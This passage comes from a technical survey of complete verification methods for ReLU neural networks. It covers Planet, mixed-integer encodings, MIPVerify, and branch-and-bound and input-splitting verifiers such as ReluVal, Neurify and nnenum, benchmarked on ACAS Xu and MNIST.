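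Suppose the small network had another hidden neuron after y, with pre-activation y + 5. Interval arithmetic puts y between −8 and 0, so the new pre-activation lies between −3 and 5 and the ReLU is unstable. The linear program raises the lower bound on y to −4, which puts the pre-activation between 1 and 5. The ReLU is then always active, so the search can skip the inactive phase.

Repeating the process can help when the linear programs include the conditions of the query. In the search for a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, the first triangles limit a to at most (x1 + x2 + 4)/2 and b to at most (−x1 − x2 + 4)/2, so the two conditions restrict x1 + x2 to the range from −2 to 2. With these bounds, the new triangles limit a to at most (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and b to at most (−x1 − x2 + 2)/2, and the conditions force x1 + x2 to be 0. Both outputs are then 0, which contradicts the query, so two rounds of tightening would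 make the search in the table unnecessary.

Solving two linear programs per neuron per round takes much longer than interval arithmetic. Planet does this work once, for the whole input region, and keeps the resulting approximation throughout the search. Bunel and colleagues later found that rebuilding the bounds after each split solved more queries on ACAS Xu, despite the extra computation.

### MaxPool and a digit classifier

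Planet can also handle MaxPool nodes, each of which outputs the largest of a group of inputs. Image classifiers commonly use them to reduce the size of a layer, often after a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A verifier needs no special method for a convolutional layer, which is linear before its activation function, but MaxPool nodes are nonlinear, so a verifier that supports only ReLUs cannot handle a network containing them directly.

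For a MaxPool node with inputs x1 to xk and lower bounds l1 to lk, Planet's relaxation requires y to be at least as large as every input and adds one upper limit:

y ≤ (x1 − l1) + … + (xk − lk) + max(l1, …, lk).

The limit is valid because each term in brackets is at least 0, and if xj is the largest input, its own term and the maximum at the end add up to at least xj. The limit can be loose. With two inputs between 0 and 1, it allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, so a separate upper bound on the node is useful. During the search, the SAT solver can split a MaxPool node by choosing which input is the largest.

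Reluplex had no MaxPool support, so Bunel and colleagues had to convert these nodes before they could compare the two tools. They replaced each maximum of two inputs with

max(x1, x2) = max(x1 − x2, 0) + max(x2 − l2, 0) + l2.

A node with four inputs needs three such maxima, which take six ReLUs. Three of the ReLUs are always active because x2 is never below l2, but the other three can add cases to the search.

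Ehlers tested Planet on a small MNIST network with a MaxPool layer. The paper gives the network's size as 1,341 nodes, although the listed layer sizes add up to 1,357. Most of these nodes have no phase to determine. Ehlers counts 2^162 phase combinations, while the listed layers imply 2^210. Both are far below the 2^300 combinations for an ACAS Xu network, so the larger node count does not make this a harder search problem.

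One set of queries tested whether noise could make the network misclassify an image. Planet finished in under two minutes when the noise was limited to 8%, but with a 12% limit it had no answer after four hours. As with Reluplex, a larger region leaves more ReLUs unstable, and in Planet it also enlarges their triangles. Urban and Miné consider Planet much more scalable than the earlier methods, but note that difficult queries still timed out.

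MNIST robustness queries later became a common test for verifiers, and Planet did poorly on larger networks. In their 2019 paper, Bunel and colleagues tested Planet on a convolutional MNIST network with 1,226 ReLUs. They selected the queries that a mixed-integer solver could finish within 100 seconds, and Planet timed out on all of them at the same limit. They had trained the network to be robust, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its size.

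### Vehicle collisions and the test with Gurobi

Planet's main test used a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, given six numbers that describe their trajectories. The network has a layer of 40 hidden units, a MaxPool layer, another 19 hidden units and two outputs. Ehlers produced 500 queries by using binary search to find the largest region around an example where the prediction stays the same. The search closes in on the region size at which the answer changes, so some queries are only just true or false.

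Ehlers also ran the queries on Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices, and both were impractically slow on the original problem. When Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. The constraints do not change the answer to any query, since every true behaviour of the network already satisfies them. They tighten the solver's relaxation, which lets it reject impossible cases sooner.

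This suggests that much of Planet's performance came from the relaxation. Gurobi matched Planet once it had the same constraints, even though it lacked Planet's phase inference and specialised conflict clauses. Researchers who wanted a faster verifier therefore had reason to improve the bounds before the search.

The test is weaker evidence about the search itself. Gurobi is a commercial solver with highly developed search methods, while Planet solved its linear programs with GLPK, a free and slower library. Planet's search could have been better than Gurobi's and still have done worse in the test because each linear program took longer to solve. Testing a version of Planet that used Gurobi for its linear programs would have helped separate the two effects. Bunel and colleagues also kept GLPK in Planet when they compared it with their own methods, which used Gurobi, and they warn readers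 to take the difference into account.

The collision queries may also have been too easy to show how much the search matters. In the comparison by Bunel and colleagues, most solvers finished all 500 in about ten seconds each. Reluplex was among the fastest despite its looser relaxation, so these queries could be solved quickly without the triangle relaxation.

On the deeper ACAS Xu networks, Planet solved fewer queries than Reluplex within the two-hour limit and found none of the counterexamples, even though it explored each sub-problem faster. On a sample of 20 queries, Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 milliseconds per sub-problem for Planet and 0.30 seconds for Reluplex. Planet had no rule for choosing the most useful ReLU to split. It could also report a counterexample only after fixing the phase of every ReLU, whereas Reluplex can find one earlier, while it repairs an assignment.

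## Mixed-integer encodings and the role of neuron bounds

Once Ehlers gave Gurobi the triangle constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most of the collision queries. A mixed-integer encoding can include those constraints from the start if its constants come from bounds on each neuron. Much of the progress with such encodings in 2017 and 2018 came from better bounds, while a commercial solver performed the search.

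A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first drops this requirement, so that a 0/1 variable can take any value from 0 to 1. If this linear relaxation does not settle the query, the solver branches by picking a variable with a fractional value and creating two subproblems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. It then treats each subproblem, or node, the same way.

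### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

Take a ReLU with output y and a pre-activation x between l and u. The encoding adds a variable z, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

If z is 0, the third inequality forces y to 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x is never below l. If z is 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y equals x, and y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which again excludes nothing.

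The variable z therefore determines which of the two upper limits applies. Constants larger than u and −l would work as well, so a modeller who does not know l and u can replace both u and −l with one big number M, which gives the big-M encoding its name.

Every valid constant gives the same ReLU when z is 0 or 1, so the choice of constant does not change the final answer. It does change the linear relaxation, where z can be fractional. When the constants are the neuron's own bounds, multiplying the third inequality by −l/(u − l) and the fourth by u/(u − l) and adding the results cancels z and leaves y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). This is the upper side of Planet's triangle, so the linear relaxation is exactly the triangle relaxation.

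In the two-neuron network, where both pre-activations lie between −4 and 4, the upper limits are:

- a ≤ 4·z_a and a ≤ x1 + x2 + 4(1 − z_a)
- b ≤ 4·z_b and b ≤ −x1 − x2 + 4(1 − z_b)

Averaging each pair gives the same two limits as Planet's triangles, and adding those again gives y ≥ −4. The first linear program proves that y is always greater than −5, so the solver never branches.

With M in place of 4, the same calculation gives only y ≥ −M. The relaxation attains this bound at x1 = x2 = 0, with both 0/1 variables at 1/2 and both outputs at M/2. Even M = 5 is too large to prove the property, and with M = 1,000,000 the bound is −1,000,000. Fixing one phase hardly helps, because if b is inactive, a can still reach (M + 4)/2. So the solver has to fix both phases in every branch and check all four patterns.

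### Reluplex's comparison with Gurobi

Katz and colleagues used an encoding of this kind when they compared Reluplex with Gurobi, and in their appendix they describe M as "a very large positive constant". Their version also loosens the lower bound on the output by replacing y ≥ x with y ≥ x − M(1 − z), so in the relaxation a ReLU with pre-activation 3 can output 0.

This probably explains why Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split cases, because fixing a few phases among 300 gave the solver almost no information about the rest. Commercial solvers try to shrink oversized constants before they branch, so Gurobi may have worked with something better than the raw encoding. Katz and colleagues did not run it with neuron bounds, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much the constant hurt performance. They compared Reluplex with a weak mixed-integer encoding, which is little evidence of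 what a good one could do.

A huge M also causes numerical trouble. Solvers typically accept a value as 0 if it is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0. With M = 1,000,000, a supposedly inactive ReLU could then output 10.

### From a single constant to separate bounds

At least four other groups published mixed-integer verifiers in 2017 and 2018. Lomuscio and Maganti wrote *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), and Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess wrote *Maximum resilience of artificial neural networks* (2017). Dutta and colleagues presented the method behind their tool Sherlock in *Output range analysis for deep feedforward neural networks* (2018), and Fischetti and Jo published *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (2018).

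Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake compare the four with their own verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. By their account, the first three used one constant per ReLU, M = max(−l, u), while Fischetti and Jo kept l and u separate. Cheng's group and Dutta's group computed bounds by interval arithmetic. Cheng's group and Fischetti and Jo also solved a mixed-integer program for each neuron, which gives the best possible bounds but can take exponential time in the deeper layers.

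Using one constant M per ReLU, instead of separate lower and upper bounds l and u, loosens the relaxation when the bounds are asymmetric. It changes nothing in the two-neuron network because the bounds there are symmetric. But if l is −1 and u is 9, then at a pre-activation of 0 the triangle relaxation allows an output of at most 0.9, whereas the relaxed encoding with M = 9 allows 4.5.

### How MIPVerify computes bounds

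Tjeng and colleagues published their verifier as MIPVerify. It uses separate bounds, which it computes by a method they call progressive bounds tightening. For each ReLU, it first computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If that bound is 0 or less, the ReLU is always inactive and MIPVerify moves on. Otherwise it computes the lower bound, and if that is 0 or more, the ReLU is always active. MIPVerify solves linear programs for tighter bounds only if interval arithmetic can't show that the ReLU is always active or always inactive.

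Suppose three more hidden neurons follow y in the small network, with pre-activations y − 1, y + 9 and y + 5. Interval arithmetic puts y between −8 and 0. The first neuron's upper bound is −1, so it is inactive, and the second's lower bound is 1, so it is active. The third's bounds are −3 and 5, which don't determine its state, but a linear program shows that it is active, as in the Planet example. MIPVerify would solve two linear programs, both for the third neuron, while Planet would solve six because it minimises and maximises every neuron.

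Bound tightening can stop once a ReLU's phase is known, because the ReLU then needs no 0/1 variable and tighter bounds would not improve its encoding. The program replaces it with y = 0 or y = x, so the search does not branch on it. The program also leaves out any output class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class, since the network can never predict it.

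MIPVerify also computes all bounds over only the perturbation region, the set of images within ε of the one being verified. A verifier could instead compute one set of bounds that holds for all possible images and reuse it, but those bounds would be much wider.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each idea by removing it. They used an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. Times are averages per image.

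| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Search (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds for all images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant M = max(−l, u) | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.00% |

The third row excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on computing the reusable bounds. The single constant made the verifier about 1,300 times slower, and most of the extra time went into computing bounds. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers use the encoding of earlier ones, so a looser encoding of one layer widens the bounds in the next and leaves more phases undecided. The constant in this test still came from each neuron's own bounds. The constant in Reluplex's comparison was larger, although the networks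 were different.

None of the four other verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues estimated their speed from these figures instead of running them. They expected MIPVerify to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three that use a single constant and at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's.

### What MIPVerify could verify

MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change, here in the l-infinity norm, that produces a chosen wrong class. The networks were small MNIST classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from the 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues that introduced Fast-Lin, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. Different computers could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 100. Gurobi, which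 had done worse than Reluplex when the encoding used a very large M, was much faster than Reluplex when used in MIPVerify.

In the same experiment, the best lower bound that the incomplete verifiers proved was less than half the true minimum distortion. For a network robust up to a distortion of 0.1, they might prove robustness only up to some value below 0.05.

MIPVerify attracted most attention for its result on the 4,804-ReLU classifier. For each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, it either found an adversarial example within ε = 0.1 or proved that none existed. It found one for 4.38% of the images, including the 1.89% that the network misclassifies unaltered. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the network's error, had reached 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method had failed to prove 5.82% robust. The attack had therefore missed 27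 vulnerable images, and the earlier method had failed on 144 robust ones. The run took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

On average, 121 of this network's 4,804 ReLUs were unstable for each image, and only these needed 0/1 variables. For more than 95% of the images, the solver did not branch. Results for other networks are similar. The error column gives the range in which the true adversarial error lies, and ε is 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

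| Network | Trained against | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Wrong classes ruled out by bounds (mean) | Time per image (s) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 | 14.36–30.81% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 | 4.21–7.21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
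| MNIST, large convolutional | Linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 | 2.73–2.74% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Linear-programming bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 | 77.29–77.60% |

The smallest network took the longest to verify. The two small convolutional networks have identical layers, but one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The number of unstable ReLUs predicts verification time better than the total number of ReLUs does, but not perfectly. The CIFAR-10 network has by far the most unstable ReLUs and was still among the fastest to verify, partly because bounds alone ruled out about seven of its nine wrong classes.

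The claim that MIPVerify handles over 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier, comes from the CIFAR-10 network. Fewer than 2% of those ReLUs were unstable. The network is a poor classifier, with an error of 72.93% on unchanged images, which left only about 27% of the test set to check for robustness. MIPVerify proved 22.40% of the test set robust, found adversarial examples for another 4.36%, and timed out on the remaining 0.31% after 20 minutes per image.

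All five networks had been trained for robustness, which tends to leave most ReLUs stable near a given image. This effect can be limited to roughly the distance used in training. In the 4,804-ReLU network trained for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. The results therefore do not carry over to networks of the same size that were not trained for robustness.

On the 500-ReLU network, MIPVerify timed out on 16% of the images, though the incomplete verifier that came with the network's training method had already proved 372 of those robust. Many of the network's weights were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero. This cut the mean time from 312 to 70 seconds and the timeouts to 3%, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

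Replacing the Gurobi solver with GLPK, the free library that Planet used, raised the mean time on the 4,804-ReLU network from 3.5 to 36 seconds and left nearly 4% of the images undecided.

### A tighter encoding of one neuron

The triangle is the tightest linear relaxation of a ReLU when only the range of its pre-activation is known. But the pre-activation is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own bounds. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show how to use those bounds to tighten the relaxation.

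At the input (2, −2) in the two-neuron network, the pre-activation of a is 0, so its output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 2. This input is a corner of the input square, so it is not an average of other points in the square. A relaxation that took the two inputs into account could therefore be exact there.

The new encoding has one upper limit for every subset of the neuron's inputs. For neuron a, the full set and the empty set give the two big-M limits. The other two subsets give

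- a ≤ x1 + 2
- a ≤ x2 + 2

Both inequalities are valid because each input lies between −2 and 2. At (2, −2), the second reduces the limit on a to 0. At (0, 0), the limit is still 2, because this point is midway between the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), where a is 4 and 0 respectively. No linear relaxation of this one neuron can be tighter, so further gains require constraints that cover several neurons.

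A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such limits, and none of them is redundant. Most networks have too many to write down, so the solver starts with the big-M encoding, solves the relaxation, and looks for the limit that the solution violates most. Each input contributes one of two terms to a limit, depending on whether it belongs to the subset, so picking the smaller term for each input yields the lowest limit. For a = 2 at (2, −2) with z = 1/2, the first input can contribute 3 or 1 and the second −1 or 1. The smaller terms add up to 0, which is the bound that the limit a ≤ x2 + 2 gives at this point, so a = 2 violates it. The search takes time proportional to n. The solver then adds the violated limit as a cut, an inequality that excludes the fractional solution.

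An older encoding is equally tight but gives each neuron its own copies of its inputs, so the number of variables grows with the number of connections. Anderson and colleagues compared both with the big-M encoding on 100 robustness queries for an MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1 and with a 30-minute limit. In a longer version of the paper, they repeated the test on a network with the same layers, trained with a penalty on large weights. The times are geometric means in seconds, slightly adjusted to limit the influence of very short runs.

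| Encoding | Ordinary training | Training with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 | 9 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |
| Copies of the inputs | 890 | 1,120 |

The new cuts made the solver about 7 times faster on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. The true factors are probably higher, because the big-M encoding with Gurobi's own cuts ran out of time on 79 of the 100 queries for the first network and 30 for the second. The baseline was a plain big-M encoding rather than MIPVerify, so the test does not measure how much the cuts would add to MIPVerify's tighter bounds. Bounds also made a large difference here, settling the phase of 73.1% of the ReLUs in the second network but only 27.8% in the first.

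Anderson and colleagues also tried a larger network. Its layers were almost the same as those of the classifier on which MIPVerify had taken 3.5 seconds per image, but it was not trained for robustness. They reduced ε to about 0.04 and compared only the solver's bounds before branching. Each bound limits how far the wrong class's score can exceed the right one's, so proving robustness requires a bound below 0. The big-M relaxation gave a bound of 302 in 3 seconds, and the new cuts lowered it to 255 in 8 seconds. Gurobi's own cuts reached 247 but took ten minutes.

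## Branch and bound and input splitting on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues released the ACAS Xu networks and properties along with Reluplex, so other researchers could run their own tools on the same problems. ACAS Xu became the first benchmark that many verifiers shared, although researchers rarely ran exactly the same queries.

Bunel and colleagues assembled 188 queries in 2017, compared with the 171 combinations of network and property in the Reluplex paper. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, kept the original ten properties, left out two networks for property 2 and added five of their own properties. *NNV* (2020) used only properties 3 and 4 in its main comparison but ran them on all 45 networks, and *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45.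 The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* reported proofs of properties 1, 3 and 4 for all the networks to which they apply.

The choice of subset affects how to interpret a result. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of properties 3 and 4 because "clear of conflict" may be the right advice for those networks. A tool that checks these properties on all 45 networks can therefore find violations that are not faults. Properties 1 to 4 also make up 165 of the original 171 combinations, so an overall success rate depends little on the other six.

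### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound, a standard method for minimizing a function. In verification, the function is the margin by which the property holds. The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems and bounds the smallest margin in each. A relaxation gives a lower bound, and the margin at any input in the subproblem gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above zero, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the algorithm discards it. If an upper bound is below zero, the input that produced it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm splits the subproblem and continues.

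Branch-and-bound verifiers can differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues varied these parts separately and built three verifiers, BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB.

| Method | Next subproblem | Split | Lower bound | Search for a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | No priority | A ReLU that needed repeated repairs | Loose relaxation with y ≤ u | Repairs an assignment |
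| Planet | No priority | A ReLU, with no rule for choosing it | Triangles, built once | Only after fixing every phase |
| reluBaB | Lowest bound first | First unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | Triangles, rebuilt after each split | Tries random inputs |
| BaB | Lowest bound first | Longest side of the input box | Triangles, rebuilt after each split | Tries random inputs |
| BaBSB | Lowest bound first | Side of the input box that promises the best bound | Triangles, rebuilt after each split | Tries random inputs |

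BaB and BaBSB cut the input region in half instead of fixing the phase of a ReLU. Each half is still a box, so the verifier can recompute every layer's bounds from the new input limits. Fixing a ReLU in the fourth layer, by contrast, does not easily tighten the bounds in the first three.

To choose which side of the box to cut, BaBSB tries each one in turn. It estimates the lower bound for both halves with a fast method from research on robust training, which takes about as long as one backward pass through the network. It then makes the cut for which the lower of the two estimates is highest. With five inputs, each choice requires estimates for ten boxes.

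### Four boxes for the small network

Input splitting can prove the property of the two-neuron network with nothing more than interval arithmetic. On the whole square, interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −8, which is too low to show that y is always greater than −5. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 puts x1 + x2 between −4 and 2 in the left half. There a is at most 2 and b at most 4, so y is at least −6. The right half gives the same bound by symmetry. Cutting both halves at x2 = 0 completes the proof:

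| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 0 | [−4, 0] |
| [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] | [−4, 0] | 0 | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] |
| [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−4, 0] |
| [−2, 0] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−4, 0] |

The search takes seven interval calculations, counting the square and its two halves, while splitting a ReLU needed only two cases for the same network. But input splitting does not have to determine any phases. Both ReLUs are still unstable in the last two boxes, and the proof succeeds because their ranges are small enough.

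### Fewer nodes at a higher cost

Bunel and colleagues gave every method two hours per query, 20 GB of memory and a single core of an Intel i7-5930K processor. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries (79.26%). BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. It reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

They also measured each method's average time per subproblem, or node, on a sample of 20 queries. The last column of the table converts these averages into the approximate number of nodes each method could explore in two hours. MIPplanet is their mixed-integer encoding with neuron bounds from Planet's relaxation.

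| Method | Time per node (seconds) | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 | 3,400 |

BaBSB spent about 1,200 times as long on each node as Planet did but solved far more queries. It is slow because it solves linear programs at each node to recompute the bounds of the hidden neurons. The tighter bounds let it discard large parts of the input region early, so it needs far fewer nodes.

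The gain came mainly from a better choice of which side of the input box to cut. BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they make this choice, and BaBSB's method reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about ten. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, so splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself. It helped mainly by keeping every subproblem a box, which makes the fast estimates that BaBSB uses to choose a side easy to compute.

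reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet, although both split ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation. Bunel and colleagues credit the rebuilding of the bounds after each split. In a separate test, they shrank the input box around a network's minimum and compared the rebuilt relaxation with one that kept its original triangles. The rebuilt relaxation gave much better lower bounds, especially on the deeper ACAS Xu networks.

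Unlike Planet, reluBaB also searches in a different order, looks for counterexamples earlier and uses Gurobi instead of the slower GLPK, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of rebuilding. But the faster solver cannot be the main reason for reluBaB's success, because reluBaB took over 1,000 times as long per node as Planet.

Better bounds also sped up the mixed-integer encoding. On ACAS Xu, it was much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Using one constant per ReLU instead of separate lower and upper bounds also slowed it, as Tjeng and colleagues found on MNIST.

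### ReluVal: intervals that keep track of the inputs

BaBSB relies on linear programs for its bounds. ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' verifier, also splits the input box but uses no solver. It computes bounds with symbolic intervals, which store each neuron's lower and upper bounds as linear expressions in the inputs.

Wang and colleagues explain the idea with a small steering network. Its inputs are a distance d between 4 and 6 and an angle t between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2d + 3t and d + t, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires the output to be at most 20. Both pre-activations are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so the output could be anywhere from 0 to 22. ReluVal instead subtracts the two neurons' symbolic expressions and gets d + 2t,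 which lies between 6 and 16.

This works only while the phase of each ReLU is known. At an unstable ReLU, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and the upper one with the largest value the neuron can reach, so it no longer tracks how the neuron depends on the inputs. In the two-neuron network both ReLUs are unstable, so symbolic intervals give the same −8 as ordinary ones, and ReluVal would have to split the square into the same four boxes.

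If the bounds do not prove the property, ReluVal runs the network on the midpoint of the box to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half.

ReluVal scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by the largest gradient of the output with respect to that input, then cuts the input with the highest score. In the steering network, the gradient is 1 for d and 2 for t, so the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 4 = 8, and ReluVal would cut t. With ordinary intervals, cutting t at 3 gives an upper bound of 20, which proves the property, while cutting d at 5 gives 21, which does not.

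An unstable ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1 depending on the input, so ReluVal computes a range for each gradient. If that range shows that the output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each technique on ACAS Xu. Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive cuts by 49% and the running time by 99.99%, because each extra level of cuts can double the number of boxes. Using gradients to choose which input to cut reduced the average number of successive cuts by another 11% and the time by 96%. The check for rising or falling outputs reduced the time by 17%.

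ReluVal also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors cannot produce a false proof. Reluplex had no such protection, and Wang and colleagues report that it returned counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that have none. They left those networks out of the comparison.

Splitting the input can also show where a network fails. In one test on ACAS Xu, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and the correct advisory was "strong right". ReluVal divided this range into about 262,000 pieces and found that all the violations lay above 6,402 feet.

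### ReluVal and Neurify on 15 properties

Later in 2018, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, presented a successor called Neurify. It keeps linear expressions even for an unstable ReLU. If the pre-activation is x, with bounds l and u, Neurify places the output between two parallel lines:

u·x / (u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

The upper line is the top side of Planet's triangle, so Neurify, like Planet, proves the property of the two-neuron network without a split.

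When a split is necessary, Neurify divides an unstable ReLU into its two phases. It chooses the ReLU by the gradient of the output and passes the resulting linear constraints to a solver. If the solver finds a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the network on it to check whether it is genuine, and splits another ReLU if not.

The table gives the published times in seconds. A ">" marks a total that includes a timeout.

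| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |
| 11–15 (added by Wang and colleagues) | >383,890 | 1,342 | 153 |

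ReluVal settled property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, whereas Reluplex had not finished all of them after five days. ReluVal also settled property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle in the original experiments.

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but this figure depends heavily on how the average is taken. The speed-ups on individual properties range from about 1 to more than 24,000 times. Reluplex's total time across all properties was at least 8.5 times ReluVal's. ReluVal's total was about nine times Neurify's, whereas the advertised average speed-up for Neurify is 20 times.

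Some of the gain probably came from hardware. Each half of a cut box is a separate problem, so ReluVal can check many boxes at once, and it moves work between processor cores when some finish early. The paper's abstract mentions an 8-core machine, but a later section describes a 16-core server. Reluplex is much harder to run in parallel. If Reluplex used one core and the table gives elapsed time, ReluVal used more total processor time on properties 2, 3 and 9, even assuming it had only eight cores. Bunel and colleagues avoided this problem by running every method on a single core.

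Reluplex's listed time for property 8 is almost exactly 12 hours, so it may be an unmarked timeout, although Katz and colleagues had found a counterexample in a little over 11 hours. Proving property 5 also proves property 11, because both cover the same inputs of the same network and property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score of all, while property 11 only requires it to score lower than "clear of conflict". Neurify was run on eight cores, and its comparison reuses the earlier Reluplex and ReluVal times.

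Even so, parallel hardware cannot explain the largest differences. On property 6, ReluVal was more than 4,700 times faster than Reluplex, and Neurify was about 30 times faster than ReluVal.

### nnenum and exact enumeration

ReluVal and Neurify use relaxations and split only when the bounds are too loose. Bak and colleagues introduced nnenum in *Improved geometric path enumeration for verifying ReLU neural networks* (2020), and it can instead follow the exact set of values through the network. It represents this set as a star set, which consists of linear inequalities on the inputs and a linear function that maps the inputs to the current layer. When the set includes both positive and negative inputs to a ReLU, nnenum splits it in two at zero.

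In the two-neuron network, the first split is along the line x1 + x2 = 0. On one side y is −x1 − x2, and on the other it is x1 + x2. The second ReLU changes phase along the same line, so no further split is needed. A linear program finds a minimum of −4 on each side.

Exact enumeration can produce a huge number of pieces on a larger network. nnenum avoids some of them by also using approximations at several levels of precision, while remaining complete. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists ACAS Xu among the benchmarks that nnenum entered that year. The new version of nnenum had added bounds similar to those of the bound-propagation methods CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019).

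### Five inputs and 784 inputs

ACAS Xu is a good test of how well a verifier searches, because the networks are small but a single pass of approximate bounds often fails to prove their properties. *NNV* reports that a method using zonotopes, symmetric shapes that approximate the possible values, proved property 3 for 2 of the 45 networks and property 4 for 1. Approximate star sets proved them for 29 and 32 networks, respectively. A verifier that can split the remaining cases efficiently therefore has a large advantage.

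Input splitting also benefits from ACAS Xu's small number of inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that the error of interval arithmetic shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the boxes. But halving the width in every direction produces 2^d boxes for a network with d inputs, which is 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Using gradients to choose which input to split avoids many of these boxes, but a single pixel usually has little influence on the result, so each split tightens the bounds less.

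ReluVal's own results on MNIST show the difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images with a network of two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. ReluVal proved 956 images robust at a distance of 1 and 721 at a distance of 2. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 39.4% on 5,000 images for distances up to 5, which apparently combines the results for the same 1,000 images at five distances. If so, ReluVal succeeded in only about 10% of the cases at distances of 3 to 5.

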